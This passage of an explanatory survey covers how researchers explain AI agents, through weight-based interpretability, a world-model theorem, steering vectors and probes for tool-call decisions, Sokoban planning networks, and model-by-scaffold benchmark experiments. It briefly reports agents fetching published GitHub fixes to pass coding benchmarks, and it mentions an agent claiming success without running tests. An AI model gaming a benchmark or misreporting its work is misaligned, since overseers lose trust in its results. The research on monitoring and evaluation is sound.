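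output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

If λ₁ is large and positive, inputs that point along v₁ in either direction raise the output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that a few such terms often had a recognisable meaning in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones.

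The formula is true for every x, so it needs no input distribution. Understanding it still requires knowing what x stands for, which is easy when x₁ is the brightness of a pixel. If x₁ is an activation from an earlier layer, an investigator has to interpret the earlier layers or look at inputs that make it large. Combining the layers into one formula soon becomes impractical because each layer doubles the degree. Two layers give terms of degree four, and ten give terms of degree 1,024, even without counting attention. The method also does not explain a standard network that is already trained.

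Researchers can also train a network so that most of its weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) looks for the smallest part of such a network, or circuit, that can still do a chosen task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar training loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also describes linear maps trained to translate between a sparse model and an existing dense one, which might let researchers use the sparse model to study the dense one.

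*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights. In sparse models, including one trained on code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the paper's tests. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with 70 million parameters. Both papers rely on data, and the choice of data can affect the explanation. One weight can belong to several circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits its role on one set of texts may be incomplete for another.

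### Estimating an average without running the network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) come closer to using weights alone by estimating a network's average output without running it on any input.

A single neuron illustrates the basic idea. Suppose its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the neuron's weights are 3 and 4, the sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron then replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would give a typical error of 0.03.

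After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so their means and variances don't fully describe them. Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, and update them layer by layer up to the output. In wide networks, each further order of cumulant makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or about 330,000 weights, the best versions of the method had a squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With two hidden layers the error was about a thousand times smaller, but with eight, sampling was more accurate than the version that tracked the most cumulants. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities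 of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. Sampling with that much computation would almost certainly have missed events that rare.

Wu and colleagues used no data in this calculation, but they did assume that the inputs follow a bell curve, which a short formula describes exactly. Nobody has such a formula for the contexts of a coding agent. The networks also had random weights, so they had learned nothing to explain. The researchers list both trained networks and distributions known only through samples as open problems. For trained networks, they expect to need a record of the training as well as the final weights.

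Their larger conjecture is that, given such a record, analysis can match or outperform any method of estimation. If this is right, analysis should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play. It would still have to use the rules of chess. Similarly, analysis of an AI agent would have to use information about how its tools, environment and scaffold behave.

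A researcher could try to supply the missing distribution by generating contexts from the language model, whose weights assign a probability to every possible text, and then study how the model responds to them. This requires running the network, and the generated contexts would resemble a real agent's only if the model predicted its surroundings well. A real agent's context includes text that the network didn't write, such as test logs and error messages. The network may assign a high probability to a log showing that the tests passed, but the log's actual contents depend on the program being tested.

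### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's policy must contain accurate information about how its environment responds. This is the strongest formal result so far in support of explaining an agent's behaviour by its internals. A "world model" here is an estimate of the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.

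The theorem makes these assumptions:

- **Environment:** it has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities don't change over time. It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- **Agent:** it observes the state fully, receives a goal, and always chooses the same action given the same goal and history.
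- **Goals:** each consists of steps to complete in order, such as "reach s at some point, then move to s′ immediately", or of a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- **Competence:** for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

If p is the true probability of a transition, the agent's policy is enough to calculate an estimate p̂ with an error of at most:

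|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if p is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of depth 201, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. With the same δ and depth, a transition with a probability of 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.003, so the agent may have learned nothing about it.

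### Extracting the model

The proof includes a procedure for getting the estimate, which works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely it is that restarting a server in a certain state will fix it. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- take action A first, then restart the server in that state ten times, with at most k successes;
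- take action B first, then do the same, with more than k successes.

The agent's first action shows which option it is pursuing, so the researcher needs only that action and can skip the ten restarts. The researcher repeats the question with larger values of k until the agent switches from B to A. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect agent switches at k = 3. The procedure subtracts a half from this k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

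An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only while the two options have fairly similar chances of success. This limits how far the switching point can be from the expected number of successes, which gives the error bound.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals with up to 50 repetitions, the estimates had an average error of 0.16 with agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.03 with agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence condition. These agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model but provides little evidence about agents without a built-in one.

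The theorem doesn't apply to agents that can pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to identify an action that is at least as good as the others. If it chooses A over B to reach some state at the next step, the chances might be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.002 and 0.001, or even equal.

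*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, showing that the result also holds for agents that choose at random and for agents that observe only part of the state. For agents that choose at random, δ must be below one half, because above that an agent could toss a coin between A and B every time and reveal nothing. Agents that observe only part of the state are closer to a language model, which receives only its context.

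Cifuentes points out that the second extension covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. How much the theorem implies about a language-model agent therefore depends on whether success means that the program works or that the test log shows a pass.

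### What "contains" means

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations because the world is its own best model. The outfielder example rests on a similar view. The theorem implies that a broadly competent agent's policy must carry some information about how its surroundings work. It doesn't apply to the outfielder example, because a fielder who could only catch balls would not be general enough.

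However, a policy can carry this information without having a part that represents it. If a policy were an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal, the procedure would extract the transition probabilities from the table, although no entry stands for any of them. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit. They say they have proved that the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Someone like Chemero could accept the theorem and still deny that the agent works by processing representations.

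The theorem also gives only limited support for reading weights. The procedure observes only the agent's choices, so it would work on a network whose weights are secret. The researcher has to run the policy on carefully chosen goals, and has to know the environment's states and actions in advance to write them. The theorem doesn't show where in the weights the information is, or that anyone could find it there.

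### Facts from after training

Even a perfect world model would cover only part of what determines a run. It could supply an estimate of the transition, T, in the product that gives the probability of a trajectory, but not the starting state or the scaffold function. In the earlier folder search, if a user put the file in the twelfth folder after training ended, the weights can't contain that fact, even if they contain everything about how folders work.

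The transitions can change too, although the theorem assumes they don't. A website might replace its login page a month after training. The model extracted from the policy could then describe the old page accurately, while the agent's attempts to log in depend on the new one. If the agent reads an error message and finds another way in, the information it needed came through the context.

In such a case, the extracted model might still help to explain a failure. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure also works if the agent acts competently according to its own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. The procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. An investigator could compare the recovered model with how the website now behaves to find out whether the agent failed because it was acting on an outdated model.

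## What the network's activity shows while the agent works

Changing a login page after training doesn't affect the network's weights, but the new text affects its activations once the agent has read it. Researchers can record these activations at each step, compare them between runs, and alter them to see whether the agent acts differently. They have closely studied one decision that agents make repeatedly, which is whether to call a tool or reply in text.

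### One verb and one vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this decision mainly in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 36 layers. They used the model in a mode where it responds without first reasoning in text. When it calls a tool, its response begins with a special marker, so the researchers could identify a decision to call a tool just by checking whether that marker was the most probable first token.

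An agent's context contains hundreds of tokens of instructions, any of which might influence whether it calls a tool. In coding tasks, the researchers found that changing one word could often switch this decision. With a file-writing tool available, the model called the tool when the request began with "Save the function body" and replied in text when the request began with "Explore the function body". The researchers built 500 pairs of prompts like this, each pairing an execution verb, such as "write", "build" or "save", with an analysis verb, such as "discuss", "study" or "explore". They used 300 pairs to look for the mechanism and 200 to test it. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the results below describe prompts with a clear contrast.

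Each position in the text has its own vector of activations, which every layer updates. The researchers took vectors from the execution prompt and patched them into the run on the matching analysis prompt. The patch took effect at the verb in earlier layers and at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its first token, in later layers. At layer 24, patching only the last position produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

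A patched vector carries everything that differs between the two runs at that position. To find what the pairs had in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference over the 300 training pairs:

μ = average of [h₂₄(execution prompt) − h₂₄(analysis prompt)]

Here h₂₄ is the vector at the last position in layer 24. Adding μ on the held-out analysis prompts raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the execution prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

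The vector μ also shifted the marker's score by enough to account for the whole gap between execution and analysis prompts. A language model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The marker's average score was 32.28 after execution prompts and 25.11 after analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised the lower score by 7.39, and subtracting it reduced the higher score by 7.48.

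### The same vector in longer runs

Gong and colleagues next tried the vector on requests to search the web, query a database and send an email. After they adjusted its length for each kind of task, it again switched every decision in both directions.

A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The contexts were between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. The researchers applied the vector from the coding prompts, unchanged, at a single decision in an ongoing conversation. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls that Qwen3-8B would have made. Adding it induced a call in 70.0% of the cases where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length suppressed 1.5% of calls and induced none.

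So the vector affects decisions in contexts very different from the ones that produced it. But almost two thirds of the calls still occurred after it was removed, so "switches tool calls on and off" describes the selected coding prompts much better than it describes real runs. The marker's average score still fell by 5.55, which suggests that removing the vector probably weakened many calls without preventing them.

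The researchers repeated the whole procedure on six other models, finding a separate vector for each. The results on τ²-Bench varied widely:

| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

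In Qwen3.5-4B, removing the vector prevented most calls, but adding it rarely caused one. In that model, the state the vector captures seems necessary for most calls but not enough to produce them.

Stronger steering can raise the success rate, but it makes the result harder to interpret. Gong and colleagues wrote requests that implied a need for a tool without telling the model to do anything, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector from Qwen3-8B suppressed 93.1% of the calls that these requests produced, and subtracting 1.5 times the vector suppressed all of them. At the higher strength, however, a random vector suppressed 16.2% of calls in Qwen3-8B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B, so a large enough disturbance can evidently stop a call whatever its direction.

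### What the scaffold's text contributes

Gong and colleagues also investigated what made the model likely to call a tool at all. Their prompts included three kinds of text that a scaffold normally supplies: role instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and a format template for writing a call. They removed these in different combinations and measured the probability that the response would begin with the tool-call marker. They used neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" for comparison with the analysis verbs.

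| Text supplied | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 85% | 0.4% |
| No tool descriptions | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| No format template | below 0.0001% | below 0.0001% |

The template alone made a call almost certain, whatever the verb. The tool descriptions made the model respond to the wording of the request. Part of the template's effect is unsurprising, because the test counted only the exact marker that the template specifies. Without the template, the model might still have asked for the tool in another form, which the test would have missed.

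Because neutral requests already led to a call most of the time, Gong and colleagues conclude that execution verbs mostly preserve an existing tendency to make calls, while analysis verbs suppress it. They looked for the suppression in layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference between the two kinds of prompt builds up, using transcoders, which approximate part of a layer's output as a sum of many separate features. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on execution prompts. One of the analysis-prompt features pushed towards words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". Removing five suppressing features, out of 655,360, raised the rate of calls on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. When random features were removed from the same layers instead, the rate was 2.5%.

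The five features clearly cause part of the suppression, but not all of it. Verbs can also make tool calls more likely, so calling the tool is not simply a default that some verbs switch off. With the full scaffold text and a coding task but no verb, the model called the tool only 32.3% of the time. A neutral verb raised this to 86.7% and an execution verb to 100%. The model made no calls when given a greeting or an unrelated question, so the template leads to tool calls only when there is a task to do.

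Whether a verb suppresses tool calls also depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a call on 4% of requests when the only tool wrote files, but on every request when the tool submitted reviews. "Write" led to a call on 100% of requests with the file tool and 34% with the review tool.

The scaffold's text matters again after layer 24. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template after an execution verb and add support for the marker. When Gong and colleagues added μ on an analysis prompt, these heads supported the marker nearly as much as they do after an execution verb.

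An explanation of a tool call based on the network's activity thus refers to the template, which is text that the scaffold put in the context. For a single output, this is still an internal explanation, because the template is part of the context. An explanation of why this agent tends to call tools must also include the fact that its scaffold puts the template into every context, so it is a coupled explanation. A developer could change this tendency by editing the template, without changing the weights.

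### An agent that walks across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked whether an agent's activations could help to explain a series of choices directed at a goal, rather than a single choice such as calling a tool. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had to cross a square grid to a goal one step at a time. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The context always showed the whole grid as text, so the agent's mistakes couldn't come from missing information.

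The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. In 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. In grids without obstacles, all its moves were optimal, but in mazes only 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the agent was responding to the task rather than favouring a particular direction or layout.

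They then added a key. In one set of grids, the agent needed the key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it did so every time. In another set, they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% of runs in identical grids without it.

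Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. This is plausible, but they didn't look for the association in the activations. The instructions also explained the symbol for a key, which may have contributed to the detour. If they are right about the association, explaining the detour requires both the association and the key, since the association would have had no effect in a grid without a key.

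### Maps and plans in the activations

To find out what information about the grid was present in the network's activations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from layer 15. A small neural network probe classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, while a linear probe classified only 39% correctly on grids of 11 by 11. The neural network probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The researchers call the result a "cognitive map".

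These figures come from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% using those from after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, but even with these the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often moves in the same direction several times in a row.

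Arghal and colleagues interpret this as reasoning reorganising the activations, so that they hold less information about the surroundings and the longer route and more about the next move. The written reasoning could also reduce how much the activations need to hold. Once the text describes a route, the network can get the route from its context at later positions, so less of it needs to be in the activations that the researchers recorded.

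The decoded maps might help explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been the real grid. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to aim for the goal. But some of these matches would occur by chance. In an open area, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes would look optimal even on a badly wrong map. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better, with about 87% optimal there and 82.5% optimal on the decoded map.

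Patching gave weaker results than probing. The researchers replaced the network's activations with ones from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map did not change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens comes close to showing the network a different grid. So although the decoded map predicts a good deal about the agent's behaviour, the experiments don't show that the network uses it to choose a move. They also leave open whether such a map amounts to a belief.

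### Plans that can be changed in Sokoban

Researchers have shown that decoded plans control behaviour in smaller networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The networks learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules. They are recurrent, so unlike a language model, they pass their internal state from one move to the next.

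*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's activations predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it touched a box.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

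The researchers then used the probes' vectors to change the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and at first they also added a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. When the long route was for a box, the success rate was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. In the first layer, the method was much less reliable for boxes, succeeding 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

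### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* how a network of this type builds its plans. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square meant that a box or the player would move from that square in a particular direction, so the researchers could read the plan from these channels without a probe.

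They tested this by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous move. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The different numbers of channels don't distort the comparison much, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Changing the channels also gave better control than changing activations along the probes' directions. Editing the channels for the player's movement changed the chosen move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Probes are trained to predict the plan, and correlated channels help them do so.

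After identifying the channels, the researchers could interpret some of the weights. Small blocks of weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two routes compete, the stronger one inhibits the other. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

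The theorem of Richens and colleagues left open whether an agent uses the information about its environment that its policy contains. In the Sokoban network, some weights encode how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend its plans. Researchers can explain this much partly because the whole board is visible, the rules never change, and the network stores its own plan between moves, none of which is true of a coding agent.

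### Information that doesn't control the action

Studies of language models that use tools show a wider gap between reading information and controlling behaviour. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-32B to detect whether the result of one tool call supplied an input to a later one. For instance, an agent may look up a customer and then use the customer's number to look up an order. Given one dependent pair of calls and one independent pair, the probe ranked the dependent pair higher 87% of the time. A classifier given only the order and number of the calls did so 79% of the time, so position alone provided much of the information.

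Sun and Kazakov then patched activations between 80 pairs of runs that differed in a single dependency. The patch changed the probe's reading at a later, unpatched point, so the information had travelled through the network. It did not change the agent's next call in any of the runs. They present their result as a finding about representation, not control.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to judge, before each step, whether the task required a tool. The correct answers came from a dataset of reference runs, not from the model's own actions. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. When GPT-OSS-20B worked through the tasks itself, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. Such warnings could help someone monitoring an agent because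 they come before the agent acts.

The evidence that the probes would work elsewhere is weaker. On a second benchmark, they agreed with the reference answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. But judging by the models' error rates, about seven in eight of those steps needed a tool, so a monitor that always predicted a tool was needed would have done as well or better.

Tatsat and Shater also removed the ten features that mattered most to the probe, which changed its verdict on four of the ten steps tested for GPT-OSS-20B. They removed the features only from the probe's input, not from the running model, so the test shows what the probe depends on. As they acknowledge, it can't show what causes the model to call a tool.

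*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses one probe to detect whether a tool is necessary and another to detect whether the model is about to call one. Steering along the second probe's direction could correct both missed and unnecessary calls, which is evidence that this direction is involved in making the call. The evidence for the first probe is only correlational. Gong and colleagues' results show a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what controls the call. A probe could distinguish execution requests from analysis requests after the very first layers, but most of the state that controlled the call formed around layers 20 to 23.

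Steering can also have a large effect without revealing how the network normally works. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports that, in five models, increasing the strength of a steering vector raised the rate of tool calls from near zero to near one, and the models still mostly chose suitable tools. Holding the activations at a fixed value along the same direction also changed the rate, but over a smaller range. So adding a vector may do more than set the quantity the network normally uses.

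### When a correction breaks something else

Researchers might be able to correct an agent's wrong decisions by detecting them in the network's activity and changing that activity. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) takes this approach, with one detector and steering direction for unnecessary tool calls and another pair for missed calls. The method applies each steering direction only when its detector fires.

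Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, examined how such corrections affect individual decisions. Their system also uses a probe to detect a likely error, then adds a vector to correct it. In their main test, a model can call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline, so a model that stops making one mistake can make another instead.

With the model Phi-3.5-mini, the system intervened on 200 wrong decisions and corrected 107 of them. Another 46 became wrong in a different way, and 47 did not change. The system also intervened on 93 decisions that were already right and made 52 of them wrong, so the net gain was 55 correct decisions.

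The same change in a model's behaviour can fix an error, replace it with another, or spoil a correct action. Li and Li give the example of a model that switches from searching for flights to asking the user for information. If the user forgot to say where they were leaving from, asking is correct. If no available tool can answer the request, the model should have declined, and asking is a second mistake. If the user had given every detail, the original search was right.

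Qwen3-8B did better. Of the 52 wrong decisions that changed, 38 became right, and none of the 211 correct decisions became wrong. But the system had intervened on only six of those 211, too few to show that intervening on a correct decision is safe. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vector gained 12 decisions, while the reversed vector gained 19 and random vectors gained 29 on average, so an improvement in that model is not evidence for the supposed mechanism. Li and Li also found that steering did not always work in the layers where a probe worked well.

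### From a corrected decision to a finished task

Damage to correct decisions matters more over a whole run, as an invented example shows. Suppose a task needs ten decisions about tools and fails if any of them is wrong. If each decision is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose an intervention corrects half of the wrong decisions and breaks 5% of the right ones. Each decision is then right with probability

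0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

and the agent succeeds 37% of the time. Correcting half the errors has gained almost nothing, because there were nine times as many right decisions to break.

Each decision in a run changes the contexts that follow, but none of the steering results above shows how an altered decision affects the rest of a long task. Li and Li look only at which of the four options the model chooses. Gong and colleagues say they did not test whether an induced call used the right tool, had valid arguments or helped to complete the task.

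*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) comes closer to testing the outcome. It uses a probe to predict from the network's activity whether a tool is necessary, including in cases where the model fails to act on that information. The method then starts the model's response with text that matches the prediction, and the model continues from there. This text influences the model through its context, as a scaffold's instructions do. The method balanced accuracy against the cost of tool calls better than prompting alone or asking the model to reason first.

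Even a correct tool call may leave most of the task undone. When the coding agent is about to announce success without running the tests, adding a tool-call vector might make it call a tool, but it could just as well reopen a file as run the tests. If it does run them and they fail, it still has to repair the program. As in the retry example, its chances of doing so depend on whether the scaffold returns the test output.

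## Changing the scaffold, tools or team while the weights stay fixed

Steering can make an agent run its tests, but it can't give the agent test output that the scaffold leaves out. To measure how much the scaffold, tools and team matter in real agents, researchers change them while keeping the weights fixed.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

The basic experiment is a crossed design, which runs several models in each of several scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same limits on time and text. If a researcher ran one model only in Codex and another only in Claude Code, a difference in their scores could come from either the models or the scaffolds. Public leaderboards often have this problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold. Developers also choose their models and scaffolds together, so Bulut doesn't treat effects estimated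 from leaderboards as causal.

Each pairing has to run more than once, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They served every model in the same way and gave each run an hour. They then split the average score of model m in scaffold s on repetition r into parts:

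yₘₛᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₛ + γₘₛ + εₘₛᵣ

Here μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and βₛ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, γₘₛ, is the difference between the pairing's average and the sum of those three, and εₘₛᵣ is how far one repetition's result lies above or below the pairing's average.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, and one of its results shows how an interaction works. The model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 points across the scaffolds, the scaffold Goose averaged 62.5 across the models, and the overall average was 65.0. If the effects simply added, Qwen would score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0, or 50.3, in Goose. It scored 25.9, so the interaction is −24.4 points. Qwen scored 65.1 in OpenCode. For each of the other nine models, the best and worst scaffolds were only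 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination once, so it can't fully separate interactions from chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large over 274 tasks.

In the medical study, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores on average, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and repetition for 18%. Lewontin's warning about such shares applies here, and the shares varied with the kind of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40%.

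### Scaffold swaps and plain reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* tests whether swapping the scaffold changes results more than running the same agent again, using seven models in three coding scaffolds. The table shows how many of 45 hard programming tasks four of these models solved in each run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
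| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

At the median, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent unchanged. Swapping the model changed 26%. The agents edited similar files in all three comparisons. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, the score was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for scaffold swaps and 0.74 for model swaps.

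The exceptions depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on a larger set of 445 tasks. On that larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase was not statistically significant.

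Web access made a more obvious difference. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Offline, agents with the same weights had to repair the program themselves, so a high score could no longer come from finding the published fix.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger scaffold effect on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. Excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on the harder questions 56% of the time in ReAct and 84% of the time in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only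 6 points. Opus was the most sensitive of the Claude models to the scaffold on these questions, although Starace had expected more capable models to be less sensitive.

However, the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The third scaffold, which wrote a plan before acting, had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater scaffold. For Opus, these two scaffolds had almost equal estimated advantages over ReAct, so the tools may account for much of the 28 points.

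The number of tasks in a test matters too. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds, but the test had only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the gap was four tasks. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, even a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. *DeltaScience* (2026) gives firmer evidence of a large effect. On scientific problems, a new scaffold raised one model's score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), while swapping the model changed scores by 5.1 points in one case and 6.0 in another.

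These findings are compatible. All three coding scaffolds gave the model a command shell and the same code to work on, which may be most of what a strong model needs to repair it. Results are more likely to differ when scaffolds provide different tools or when one loses a long answer.

### Removing one part of a scaffold

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which part caused the difference in performance. In the medical study, much of the difference came from whether the agent answered at all. On calculation and record-search questions that every scaffold answered, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 percentage points.

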